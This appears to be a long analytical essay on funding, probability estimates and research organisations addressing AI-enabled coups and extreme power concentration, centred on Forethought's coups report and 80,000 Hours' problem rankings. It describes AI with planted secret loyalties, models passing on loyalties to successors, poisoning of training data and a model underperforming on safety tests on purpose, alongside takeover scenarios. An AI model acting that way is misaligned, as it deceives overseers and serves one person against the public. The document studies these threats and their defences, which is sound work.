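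| Recommended by | Planned | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom track | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness track | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |
| Average of all recommenders | No separate budget | $3.58 million |

The Freedom recommenders gave out more than three times their maximum budget, but that total is a poor measure of how much money went to opposing tyranny. Every recommender could fund applications from any track, and the fund said they did so often enough to make the distinctions between tracks less meaningful. The largest sum from the Freedom recommenders, $1,561,000, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for its work on misaligned AI. Across all recommenders, applications that targeted freedom alone received $1.11 million, while those that targeted both values received $10.71 million.

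Forethought published its report on AI-enabled coups in April 2025, shortly before applications closed on 2 May. It received $103,000 in the round, of which the Freedom recommenders contributed $6,000. The fund asks recommenders how useful additional money would be to each applicant, so they may have given little because they thought Forethought had enough already, even if they valued its work. Still, the fact that a grant came from the Freedom track is weak evidence that the money went to preventing power grabs.

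According to Granted AI, a grant listing service, the fund kept both tracks for 2026 and planned $14–28 million for them and the main track combined.

### How many public rounds were there?

80,000 Hours wrote that, as of September 2025, it knew of only one public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration, a $4 million programme. The amount and subject match those of the Future of Life Institute's 2024 programme. 80,000 Hours added that more money was available privately, but didn't say how much.

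80,000 Hours had good grounds for leaving out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks, because they covered freedom and fairness in general and much of the money went to ordinary AI safety work. A generous count would include them, since anyone eligible could apply and the fund named concentrated authority and tyranny among its reasons. That would make three public rounds by then, one from the institute and two from the fund.

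The choice of which grants to count affects the estimate of neglectedness. If *R* included only the institute's programme, it would be at most $4 million. Adding everything that the Freedom and Fairness recommenders gave in 2025 would raise *R* to about $19.8 million and cut *V* to a fifth of its value at $4 million. Both totals overstate the funding for work on power grabs, because the first includes OpenMined's prototype and the second also includes a great deal of alignment research. Even so, the public money was small until Longview Philanthropy opened a larger round in 2026.

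### Could an estimate have come first?

The institute offered its $4 million nearly a year before Davidson's first interview and more than a year before the AI Futures Project published its range. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also created its tracks in 2024, so neither funder can have been responding to the separate estimates of 2025.

Davidson's 10% estimate came too late to influence even the choice of grantees. The institute published its notices for the index and for OpenMined on 8 July 2025, and Davidson gave his estimate nine days later on the institute's own podcast. The institute therefore helped publicise the estimate after it had already committed the money.

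The institute may have had private estimates. Its staff had talked about AI risk for years, and they would not have offered $4 million to prevent something they considered practically impossible. They must have thought some form of power concentration was reasonably likely, so in a loose sense a judgement of probability did come before the grants.

It's much less clear that the institute had an estimate for power grabs in particular, or that the size of such an estimate mattered. The call required applicants to describe their expected impact in up to 200 words, but not to estimate the risk. This is weak evidence on either point, because the institute might have skipped that question even if it had its own estimate. A probability helps a funder choose between problems, and every applicant to this programme was working on the same one.

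The grants are better evidence of what worried the institute. A funder acting on a private estimate of a 10% chance of a coup would presumably have looked for work on military AI, secret loyalties or the checks on a president. The institute spent heavily on data markets and journalism, which makes more sense if it was worried about the influence of AI companies in general. Halving its private estimate of the chance of a coup might not have changed any of those choices.

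There is also no public sign that the size of the programme depended on an estimate of power grab risk. The institute said the total, between $1 million and $4 million, would depend on the number and quality of applications, and mentioned no other factor.

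## Forethought's research on AI-enabled coups and the organisations around it

While the Future of Life Institute was choosing its grantees, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar were working out in far more detail how someone could use AI to seize a state. Forethought published their report in April 2025, three months before Davidson first gave his 10% estimate. Much of the later research on secret loyalties builds on the report.

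### How Forethought came to the subject

Davidson, Max Dalton, William MacAskill and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought in its present form in mid-2024. They built it out of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which MacAskill had founded in 2018. According to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*, the foundation was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, worked on global catastrophic risks and the long-run future, and shut down in 2024. The new organisation inherited some of the foundation's legal and administrative structure but has its own staff and research agenda.

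MacAskill was an associate professor of moral philosophy at the University of Oxford before joining Forethought, according to his staff page there, *William MacAskill*. He also co-founded 80,000 Hours, another tie between the two organisations. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research for the coups report while Open Philanthropy employed them. One of the largest funders of AI safety therefore paid for much of the early work on coups through salaries, which no count of public grant rounds would include. The authors point out that the report doesn't express Open Philanthropy's views, so the salaries don't show what Open Philanthropy thought of the risk.

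The three authors had already written about parts of the problem. Davidson lists two main themes in his research, human coups and takeoff speeds, meaning how long AI would need to get from roughly human level to far beyond it. Takeoff speed matters for coups because if that step takes months rather than decades, competitors and regulators would have little time to catch up, and the people in charge of the leading company could briefly have far better AI than anyone else. Finnveden had co-written the 2023 paper on whether AI could lock in a set of values or institutions, which is about what a ruler could do after taking power. Davidson and Hadshar had written together about whether the West should have a single project to build human-level AI.

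Forethought depends on private donors. It launched with enough money from two wealthy people, whom it didn't name, to last until about March 2026. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for another $3.9 million, partly for more work on coups, and set out a 2026 budget of $4.1 million, or $5.1 million if the organisation could expand. Running Forethought for a year thus costs about as much as the Future of Life Institute's whole programme. But coups were only one of five research topics Forethought expected to cover in 2026. The others included the character of AI systems and the governance of space.

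Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) both evaluated Forethought and now recommend it to donors. Good Ventures, the foundation that has long supplied most of Coefficient's money, does not fund it. Forethought's director wrote in *Forethought has room for more funding* that Coefficient had checked with Good Ventures and learned that Forethought didn't fit the foundation's preferences at the time, but he couldn't give the reasons. Coefficient kept recommending Forethought to its other donors, so its opinion of Forethought hadn't changed, but funding from Good Ventures still depended on what the foundation wanted to support.

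### Why rulers need other people

Every ruler so far has relied on soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out decisions and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. Any of them can refuse, and enough refusals will stop a coup. Military coups rarely begin in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. They have been common elsewhere, and Forethought cites over 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010.

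The report is about what happens when AI can do all these people's work. Its authors consider systems that beat the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can also control robots good enough to replace soldiers. To show how much labour this could mean, they start from a projection that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip does about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and the authors assume that 40% of that capacity does useful work:

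10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10²³ calculations a second

Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, the company could run between a million and ten billion of them. The paper treats the upper end as more plausible, but even a million tireless experts who answer to one person would be unlike anything a plotter has had before. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that AI will outperform human experts. The paper notes that many researchers and industry leaders think this could plausibly happen within five or ten years.

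### Obedience, secret loyalty and exclusive access

The report describes three ways in which such AI could make a coup easier. In the simplest, AI systems replace officials and soldiers and openly put one leader's orders first, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. A president could plausibly justify asking for this, since heads of state often formally command the armed forces. Military AI today follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. Fully autonomous weapons would sometimes have to refuse an order that a general insists is legal, and many people would be reluctant to trust them with that decision. In a war, an army that fears defeat may well accept robots with a bad command structure.

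Secret loyalties are useful to someone who can't openly demand obedience, such as the head of an AI company. According to the report, it would currently be very hard to put one into a prominent model unnoticed, because this takes a lot of technical effort and the resulting deception is crude. This would change if AI did the company's research. The chief executive could then have each generation of models plant the loyalty in the next, as in the AI Futures Project's story. Testing a model when the army wanted to buy it would be too late, because the loyalty could be several generations old by then and the systems hiding it could put great effort into passing the test.

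Detection might improve as well, and the authors concede that hiding a loyalty may in theory be as hard as finding one. They worry more that outside auditors would probably work with weaker AI than the leading company has, and that the company might not let them see the training data or the inside of the model.

The third danger is exclusive access to the best AI. Forethought expects fewer leading AI projects because training costs are rising, the first project to automate its own research could pull far ahead, and governments may merge projects for security. Fewer people within each project may have access as well. Companies will have good reasons to keep dangerous capabilities from the public and most staff, but a chief executive can probably insist on an exemption for himself. If AI replaces the researchers, few other people inside the company may know what it can do. A secretly loyal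 model could also do badly in safety tests on purpose, so that outsiders underestimate it.

These dangers reinforce one another. An executive with openly obedient research systems can use them to plant secret loyalties, and a president with exclusive access to a superb AI adviser can ask it which military systems would support him. The report then sets out several paths to a coup and suggests rules against each.

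| Path to a coup | What the plotter needs | Main rule proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military AI that puts one leader's orders first | No single person controls enough military AI to stage a coup |
| Secret loyalty in military AI | Hidden influence over the AI that designs or runs weapons | The military uses AI from several independent projects |
| Hacking of military AI | Far better hacking ability than everyone else | AI secures critical systems before the military deploys autonomous weapons widely |
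| Secret build-up of force | Exclusive access to AI that can design and make weapons | Several government bodies oversee weapons research |
| Conventional coup or gradual removal of checks | Better strategy, propaganda and surveillance than opponents | Government AI serves no party's interests |

Only the first three need a military that has already deployed autonomous weapons. A secret build-up does not. For example, a company with a huge robot workforce could switch its factories to making drones when the government tried to break it up. This scenario makes the report's case depend less on careless generals, but it requires a company to grow very powerful without the state reacting in time.

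### Rules, audits and shared power

The broadest rule in the report is that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. This would bar them from helping with a plain military coup. The rule would be less help in a constitutional crisis, when each side claims to be acting legally. It also wouldn't cover legal acts, which may include planting a secret loyalty, so Forethought wants a separate ban on that.

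Someone also has to interpret the rules when they are unclear. If AI systems follow the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, those people gain enormous power, because they could have intentions that no other reader would guess. A committee could decide instead, but systems that always deferred to it would obey it even if it seized power. Nobody gives a supreme court that kind of obedience today, since the army would be unlikely to support judges who declared themselves the government. AI systems could also interpret the rules themselves, but they might accept a clever loophole. The researchers don't choose between these options, but recommend testing models on as many strange and extreme cases as possible and keeping the principles that fail least often.

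To enforce these rules, Forethought also calls for outside groups to attack the safeguards, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and security that holds even against a company's most senior executives. For example, a company can compute a digital fingerprint of a model right after training and store it in several safe places. If the model's fingerprint later differs from the stored copies, someone has tampered with the model.

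The last group of measures aims to distribute power. Companies would tell legislators, auditors and their own employees what their systems can do, and would share the most useful capabilities with them. Sharing dangerous capabilities widely helps terrorists, while restricting them to a few people helps anyone plotting a coup. Forethought would therefore let several trusted bodies use or monitor these capabilities and would never leave them with a single person.

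The authors accept that anyone strong enough to stage a coup could first remove these protections, but they give several reasons to adopt them anyway. A government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of oversight. Many leaders might also take power if it were easy but not fight for it, so removing easy opportunities could stop most attempts. Finally, today's leaders don't know which of them will be in a position to seize power, so almost all of them have a reason to agree on limits now.

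That last reason is the weakest. One reader of the report suggested that leaders who took the risk seriously might install their own allies at AI companies, so that any coup would be by their own side. Another reader replied that only one small group can win that contest, so nearly everyone would do better to prevent it. This is true, but people who compete for power often overrate their chances, and a leader who is already ahead may be right to expect to win.

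Forethought's advice can also conflict with advice about other risks. A single national AI project would give its leaders exclusive access to its AI and make a coup easier, so the report argues against one unless other dangers require it. But a single project could reduce racing and improve security. When Forethought launched, one staff member wrote that the more someone worries about gradual disempowerment, the more attractive a single project looks, for example one run by several countries. So people who want to prevent a concentration of power may disagree about whether to support a single project.

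### A high risk with no number

The report gives no probability. It calls the risk "alarmingly high" and says countermeasures could reduce it to a very low level if work starts at once.

The omission follows from how they framed the report. In a footnote they decline to make any claim about how many people would try to seize power this way. But a probability needs that number. Roughly, for a given country,

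P(coup) = P(someone gains the means) × P(that person tries) × P(the attempt succeeds)

The report is almost entirely about the first and last of these factors. The middle one, whether a leader would try, depends on the character of a few executives, generals and politicians, and on what they think they can get away with. The report doesn't help readers judge whether one leader in ten would try or half would. If the means are 50% likely and an attempt would succeed half the time, that is the difference between a total risk of 2.5% and one of 12.5%.

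It can still be a useful guide to policy. Someone who drafts a contract for military AI has to know how a coup could happen and what would stop it, and many of the proposed precautions require so little that they are worth taking whether the risk is 2.5% or 12.5%. A funder choosing between work on coups and work on bioweapons also needs to know more about how likely a coup is.

### Comparable to AI takeover, but more neglected

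When Davidson announced the report, he said that AI-enabled coups were comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. He quantified neither claim, but added that even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, there would still be a strong case for working on it because so few people did. In the formula for *V*, if *S* and *R* are both ten times smaller for coups than for AI takeover, *V* is the same for both, provided the two risks are equally likely and equally tractable. If *R* is instead a hundred times smaller, *V* is ten times higher for coups.

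Forethought also bases its case to donors on neglectedness. In *Donate*, it grants that misalignment is important but thinks many other areas, such as coups, are particularly neglected.

Few people were working on coups as such in 2025, so the claim that the risk is neglected is plausible in that sense. It is harder to say how neglected the defences are. Davidson pointed out that coups and takeover by misaligned AI are very similar threats, and that many of the same measures help with both, including alignment audits, monitoring AI systems and security against insiders. AI safety researchers were already working on all of these, so if their work counts towards *R* for coups, the risk is less neglected than it looks. The claim is strongest for measures that do little about misaligned AI, such as rules on who may command robot soldiers.

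Davidson had another reason that didn't depend on *p*. He thought the danger of coups might persuade governments to slow down AI even if misalignment didn't, since strong evidence of misalignment may not arrive in time. Slowing down because of coups would achieve many of the same goals. He also thought that detailed coup scenarios, which can draw on a large literature about real coups, would help people imagine AI takeover more concretely. Someone who cares only about AI takeover could therefore want to fund work on coups, so a grant for such work is weaker evidence that the funder thinks human coups are likely.

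### Would a human ruler be worse?

Before the report came out, Davidson (2025) had compared the two outcomes in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which Forethought labels a rough research note. Davidson supposes that either a human or an AI system takes over the whole world and asks which would make better use of it.

He first compares the average AI system with the average human. Evolution favoured humans who were selfish when they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from bad behaviour. AI companies, by contrast, train their systems to be helpful, honest and kind, and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members. He finds today's systems nicer than most people and expects the average future system to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does.

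But neither an average AI system nor an average person would take over, so the fair comparison is between the AI systems and the people who would. AI looks worse in that comparison because we know much less about what future AI systems will want than about how much human values vary, which leaves more room for AI systems to turn out very badly. If only those with bad values seize power, the AI systems that do so could be worse than the humans, even though AI systems are better on average.

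Davidson then questions his own account. He suggests that whether an AI system seizes power may depend less on its long-term goals than on whether it respects laws and accepts human control. If a system did take over, training would have failed to make it cooperative, but the system might still have absorbed fairly good goals. He also doubts that AI would care about things humans find incomprehensible.

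The people most willing to take over the world are likely to be self-obsessed and manipulative. A human ruler may want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which Davidson considers less likely in AI. He also expects humans to make more catastrophic mistakes, although a ruler who listened to AI advice could avoid them. However, someone who already has everything has less reason to mistreat others. Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

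The weakest point, which he discusses himself, is the assumption that future training will resemble today's. Developers are running out of internet text and may train systems mostly on automated tasks that reward whatever gets the job done. A system trained this way might aim to finish projects quickly and waste nothing, and a world run on those goals could be of little value to anyone.

One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought the essay was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Davidson, whose subject was how bad a takeover would be, asked whether the difficulty of alignment affects only how likely one is. The reader answered that it affects both, because whatever makes a system hard to align also makes its values worse when it does take over. That seems right, so any comparison of how bad human and AI takeovers would be depends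 on one's views on alignment.

Another objected that AI takeover is much more likely than a human power grab to lead to human extinction, since hardly any competent person wants everyone dead. The reply was that a ruler with AI, unlike past tyrants, wouldn't need other people and could replace almost everyone with machines he liked better. But if some humans survive, even under a terrible ruler, there is still a chance that things will improve. Davidson's essay doesn't settle how much weight to give that chance, which is largely a moral question.

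The essay also seems to clash with Davidson's August 2025 interview, in which he repeated his 10% estimate for coups and gave AI takeover about the same figure, but still ranked AI takeover as the more important risk. If human takeover is worse and equally likely, coups should rank first. The simplest explanation is that the essay compares a human and an AI ruling the world, while his 10% was for a coup in the United States, which might not lead to control of the world.

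### Could a coup prevent AI takeover?

Davidson's remark that coups would matter even at a tenth of the severity drew a sharp objection. Suppose AI takeover destroys all the value of the future and human takeover destroys 10% of it. Suppose also that a human who takes over ends the race to build AI, and with it most of the danger from misaligned systems. If *a* is the chance of AI takeover when no human takes over, the expected losses are

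without a human takeover: *a* × 100%
with a human takeover: 10%

When *a* is above 10%, human takeover is the less bad outcome, so preventing it does harm. If *a* is 22%, Christiano's figure, stopping the coup would lose 12% of the future's value.

One respondent accepted that this could follow from the numbers but rejected the assumption about *a*. They argued that a coup attempt gives misaligned AI an easy opportunity to seize power, because the plotter has to trust it and can't readily have other people supervise it. If the AI takes the country and then hands power to the plotter, alignment has probably gone well, and AI takeover was unlikely in that world anyway. So *a* should be the chance of AI takeover in cases where a human coup would succeed. If that is 4%, preventing the coup saves 6% of the future's value.

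The argument is good, but it relies heavily on the successful plotter's obedient AI as evidence, and another participant doubted that this evidence was strong enough. Misaligned systems might keep a human ruler in place for a while because he is useful, for instance in dealing with other countries, and remove him later. A coup in one country might also fail to end the international race. The defender of the first reply answered that AI able to take over a country might soon be able to end that race too, at least if the country had a big lead, but conceded that this fails if the race is close.

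Both sides agreed that anyone who thinks human takeover is far less bad than AI takeover should check how each measure against coups affects the risk of AI takeover. Alignment audits probably reduce both risks. Davidson didn't think preventing human takeover typically makes AI takeover more likely, and he preferred to judge measures one by one. The objection also fails if his essay is right that human takeover destroys as much value as AI takeover, because then no value of *a* makes a coup worth having.

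### From a report to a small field

Davidson began promoting the report the day it came out, with a long interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Forethought's head of strategic initiatives, Stefan Torges, took on finding people to put the proposals into practice, starting with coups. He worked on policy, plans for detecting secret loyalties, and getting security teams to guard against tampering as well as theft. Forethought also advises staff at leading AI companies. It reports that 80,000 Hours named its research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of problems.

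Forethought sought more people through a form, *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed on 1 February 2026. It offered contracts, seed money for new projects, introductions to funders, advice from experts, visits to its Oxford office and help with administration. Applicants could come from fields including national security, machine learning, competition law and the study of failing democracies. They didn't need a concrete idea, but they had to be willing to think about very advanced AI and able to make progress on vague problems.

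Forethought was looking for people first, whereas the funder in a grant round normally picks among projects that people already want to do. Starting with people makes sense if the main shortage is of founders rather than money. Forethought published no budget for the form and no estimate of the risk. In its fundraiser, it said it planned to support outside research on secret loyalties and to hand its work on military command structures to organisations better placed to do it.

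The clearest case of a group changing direction is Formation Research, which had received a Future of Life Institute grant to forecast lock-in. In *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, its founder recalls that Forethought was doing the conceptual work he had been attempting, "but much better and faster than me". After listening to Davidson's 80,000 Hours interview, he proposed to study AI with secret loyalties using the methods of an earlier experiment on sleeper agents, models that researchers had trained to hide their true goals. The report and the interview did redirect the organisation, but the reason he gives is that he could contribute more with concrete technical work, which would apply even if he had never heard an estimate of the risk.

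The research fellowship MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, also took up the subject within its existing programme. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon* describes a stream in which fellows adapt known techniques, such as monitoring training data and auditing models, to AI with secret loyalties. Kwon had earlier studied possible threats with Forethought and now works at Guidelight AI Standards, which develops standards for safe AI development in general.

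*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper by Kwon and colleagues for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that the threat is distinct and neglected. It reports two kinds of evidence that the threat is real. First, it is already possible to train simple secret loyalties into openly available models so that auditors who can only question the model fail to find them. Second, one widely used model consulted a particular person's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. The first finding is stronger evidence, because consulting someone's opinions, though disturbing, doesn't show that anyone deliberately trained the model to serve him.

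Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts secret loyalties by how broad they are. A model with a narrow loyalty might take one fixed action, such as approving a payment, when it receives a certain phrase, while a model with a broad loyalty would choose when and how to help its master. Only a model with something close to a broad loyalty could run a coup, so success in planting or catching narrow loyalties is limited evidence about the danger described in the coups report.

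The people in this field know one another's work well. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a post on threats and defences, draws heavily on the coups report. Girish Sastry, who supervised the post's author, had reviewed the report, and Davidson and Hadshar commented on the post. A later assessment, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, thanks Davidson, Lamerton and Kwon. Its author asks when such systems could become technically feasible and cause a catastrophe. This is useful for estimating a probability, but leaves open whether anyone would build such systems.

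Forethought, Formation Research and MATS all started with other or broader aims, so the field grew mostly by redirecting people who already worked on AI risk. Forethought says its research led to one new organisation, a venture capital firm called the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, set up the fund. Forethought describes it as focused on safety and doesn't connect it with coups.

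Forethought has also widened the range of threats it studies. The 2025 report was mainly about executives who tamper with their own company's models. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) covers attackers who plant a secret loyalty by slipping corrupted examples into the training data, which an outsider might also manage. Companies have many reasons to prevent such poisoning besides the risk of a coup.

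## 80,000 Hours's ranking of extreme power concentration

In April 2025, the month Forethought published its report on coups, 80,000 Hours published a short problem profile called "AI-enabled power grabs". By January 2026, it had renamed the problem "extreme power concentration" and ranked it second on its list, behind AI takeover and ahead of engineered pandemics. The most similar problem on the 2024 list was stable totalitarianism, and the only reason 80,000 Hours gave for keeping it out of the top tier was that it seemed unlikely.

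### Stable totalitarianism, 2022 to 2024

Benjamin Hilton's *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2022), a short profile that was still on the site in April 2024, introduced the problem to 80,000 Hours' readers. It centered on an essay by the economist Bryan Caplan, who estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours thought the risk of perpetual totalitarianism was much lower. It rated the problem "sometimes recommended" and knew of nobody working on it full-time.

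Stephen Clare (2024) then rewrote the profile under the same title and added a rough calculation for the next century. He gave a 25% chance that technology would let a regime entrench itself, a 25% chance that someone would try, and a 5% chance that they would gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003

That is 0.3%, or about 1 in 330. An earlier version of the article put the chance at about 1 in 30,000, some ninety times lower. Althaus responded to that version in *David Althaus's Shortform*. He suspected that the chance of a totalitarian or fanatical regime controlling a sizeable part of humanity's future, if not all of it, was considerably higher, perhaps over 1%. Clare had expected other countries to resist a totalitarian superpower, but Althaus replied that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan once did. 80,000 Hours revised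 the article in response to feedback, and the copy it then posted on the forum, *Stable totalitarianism*, put the risk below 1%.

Spread evenly over a thousand years, Caplan's 5% comes to about 0.5% a century. Clare's 0.3% isn't much lower, although Clare required the regime to last indefinitely and Caplan didn't. So 80,000 Hours first rejected Caplan's number and later published one fairly close to it, and the profile's rating was "sometimes recommended" both times.

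Still, this profile is the clearest example so far of a low probability estimate lowering a problem's ranking. 80,000 Hours thought a lasting totalitarian regime could be as bad as extinction, or worse, but knew of nobody working solely on preventing one. It wrote that "the only reason" the problem might not be among the most important in the world was that it seemed less likely than other catastrophes. Anyone who accepted this reasoning should have ranked the problem higher after seeing a convincing higher estimate of its likelihood.

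80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) divided the organisation's list into top problems, "emerging challenges" and other pressing problems. Stable totalitarianism became an emerging challenge, along with space governance and the moral status of digital minds. Problems in this category might turn out to rival the top ones, but they had few jobs and no developed field around them. People who took one up would usually have to work out for themselves how to contribute, and might do harm by steering a young field badly. 80,000 Hours thought AI safety had been in much the same position a decade earlier.

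### Who decides the order

Arden Koehler, the organisation's website director, described how the ranking works in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a forum discussion from before the October 2024 change. She surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, discussed the results with colleagues and made the final decision herself. She did not use a formula to combine the answers. She started from the previous list and needed reasons to change it. 80,000 Hours often moved a problem in response to a survey, feedback or world events, without first rewriting the problem's profile.

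Earlier versions of the site gave problems numerical scores. Koehler said the organisation dropped the scores because its views weren't really based on the underlying calculations, which made the list look more precise than it was. Clare's 0.3% therefore probably illustrated a judgement that the risk was low, rather than leading to it. 80,000 Hours doesn't publish the surveys, so outsiders can't tell what probability of a power grab, if any, its advisers had in mind in 2025.

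### Near the top by June 2025

80,000 Hours published "AI-enabled power grabs" on 24 April 2025. On 26 June, its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) announced a new list that placed power grabs near the top, removed stable totalitarianism and replaced the separate categories with what it called a more unified ranking. 80,000 Hours wanted to focus on the scenarios it found most severe and urgent, which involved AI, and to include dangerous concentrations of power that fell short of totalitarianism. Several other AI problems also gained prominence because the organisation had decided in April to focus on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks.

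80,000 Hours ranks the problems on the page from top priorities to those it thinks are probably less pressing, though it is "far from confident" in the exact order and fairly sure that some of it is wrong. The June announcement doesn't give the exact position of power grabs. In January, Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) reproduced the list with numbers, and extreme power concentration was second. It was still second on 80,000 Hours's site menu in July 2026, by which time the organization had renamed the first problem "Loss of control".

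| Date | Problem | Place or rating | Published probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Stable totalitarianism | Sometimes recommended | Caplan's 5% in 1,000 years, which 80,000 Hours thought too high |
| October 2024 | Stable totalitarianism | Emerging challenge | About 0.3% in a century |
| June 2025 | AI-enabled power grabs | Near the top | None |
| January 2026 | Extreme power concentration | Second | None |

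In June 2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that it was "not sure how likely or severe AI-enabled power grabs could be". Because so few people worked on the problem, it thought the problem might need more people even more than AI takeover did. It also said that power grabs might look less pressing after more research, or might add little danger if people dealt with the other problems on the list. It still placed the problem near the top, although less than a year earlier it had ranked a related problem lower because of its low probability.

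Neglectedness can't explain the rise on its own, because 80,000 Hours had found nobody focused on stable totalitarianism in 2024 either. The change of subject from stable totalitarianism to extreme power concentration probably explains more. Clare's first two factors give a chance of about 6% that someone tries to entrench a regime when the technology allows it, and his third, a 5% chance of success, brings the estimate down to 0.3%. A power grab doesn't have to be totalitarian or permanent, so it could be many times likelier than 0.3% even if nobody at 80,000 Hours had changed their mind about the risk of stable totalitarianism.

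Davidson's published 10% estimate can't have caused the move, because it first appeared on 17 July, three weeks after the announcement. He or others may have given 80,000 Hours private estimates before the announcement.

### From power grabs to power concentration

The April profile was short and, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged, largely based on Forethought's report. It sorted the danger by who seizes power: the developers of an AI system, someone who controls a military's AI, or a political leader who uses AI to crush the opposition. It proposed five measures, including monitoring how AI companies use their own models internally and inspecting those models for secret loyalties. It called the risk serious but gave no probability. It offered no career advice of its own, only links to an interview with Davidson and a general guide to careers in AI policy.

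On 12 December 2025, 80,000 Hours released Rose Hadshar's much longer version on *Narrations*, its podcast of articles read aloud. Hadshar starts with labour, noting that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. A small group with a huge AI workforce wouldn't have to persuade that many people to go along, just as it wouldn't have to persuade soldiers in a coup.

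80,000 Hours describes three ways political power could become concentrated, and power grabs are now only one of them. Most of the detail about power grabs still comes from the coups research, but Hadshar adds historical cases that make it easier to imagine a small group seizing power. In 1967, for example, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. The rest of an army may not intervene, out of confusion, fear of bloodshed or inertia.

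The second way is economic. Governments could have less incentive to look after their citizens, as in gradual disempowerment, and Hadshar adds that elections might come too rarely to matter if everything else changed fast. A country or company might also outgrow everyone else. If it started with half of the world economy and grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, it would have 99% after about 20 years. But no country has more than a quarter today, and the largest company by revenue, Walmart, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6% of the world economy. The leader would also have to give up much of its trade and stop its technology from spreading. Hadshar calls all the economic routes quite speculative, including a race to claim resources in space.

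Her third category is epistemic interference, which means damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. AI companies may hide what their systems can do. The way companies train their chatbots could make them favor the companies' interests, even if nobody intended it. A lobbyist could use AI to tailor an approach to each member of Congress, offering money and help with re-election. Hadshar considers this the least studied of the three categories and doubts that it would be enough by itself to cause extreme power concentration. It matters because the other two would hurt most people, who would presumably try to stop them if they noticed in time.

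The three also reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, control of a government makes it easier to get rich, and a confused public makes both easier. Experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which matters most.

"Power grabs" no longer fitted a profile with this scope, since a company can become dominant by selling useful products, without seizing anything. Tone may have mattered too, as Hadshar recommends less adversarial language to avoid a backlash and notes that "power grabs" sounds spicier than "power concentration". She doesn't say that this is why the title changed, but it is the closest thing to an explanation in the profile. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed "AI-enabled power grabs" on its main list page as an example of a completely new field with only a handful of people.

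The broader scope also makes extreme power concentration harder to distinguish from gradual disempowerment. In June 2026, 80,000 Hours listed gradual disempowerment separately under "emerging priorities", well below extreme power concentration, which ranked second. But the two problems share many causes. Research on how to keep governments responsive to citizens they no longer need as workers could fall under either one, depending on whether any humans would still hold power in the outcome it aims to prevent.

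### The case for second place

The profile gives no overall probability for extreme power concentration. Hadshar describes two of the mechanisms, AI replacing human workers and automated AI research giving someone a big lead, as "decently likely". In support, she cites a survey of AI researchers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI. Elsewhere she cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030.

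Readers can't multiply these figures into an estimate of the whole risk. One autonomous weapon is very far from an army that could hold a capital city, and several rival companies might share in explosive progress. The survey results also depend heavily on wording. When the question was about automating all occupations, rather than all tasks, the answer was 2116. 80,000 Hours comes closest to an overall estimate when it calls the probability "high enough to be very concerning".

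Hadshar's view of severity relies a fair amount on the common-sense view that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong. She finds the more specific arguments brittle. The obvious one is that the rulers might be tyrants, but even a kind ruler might make today's moral mistakes permanent, as a Roman emperor with this kind of power could have done with slavery. People who value political power only as protection against bad rulers would see little loss under a ruler who was certain to stay kind, so they should give *S* a lower value unless they think such rulers are very rare.

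Neglectedness contributes a lot to the ranking. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its career guide, estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. A few dozen people work on power concentration, not all of them full-time. If they number 40, alignment and control has 25 times as many people. One more person working on power concentration would then do as much good as one more in alignment, even if the product of probability, severity and tractability were only a twenty-fifth as large.

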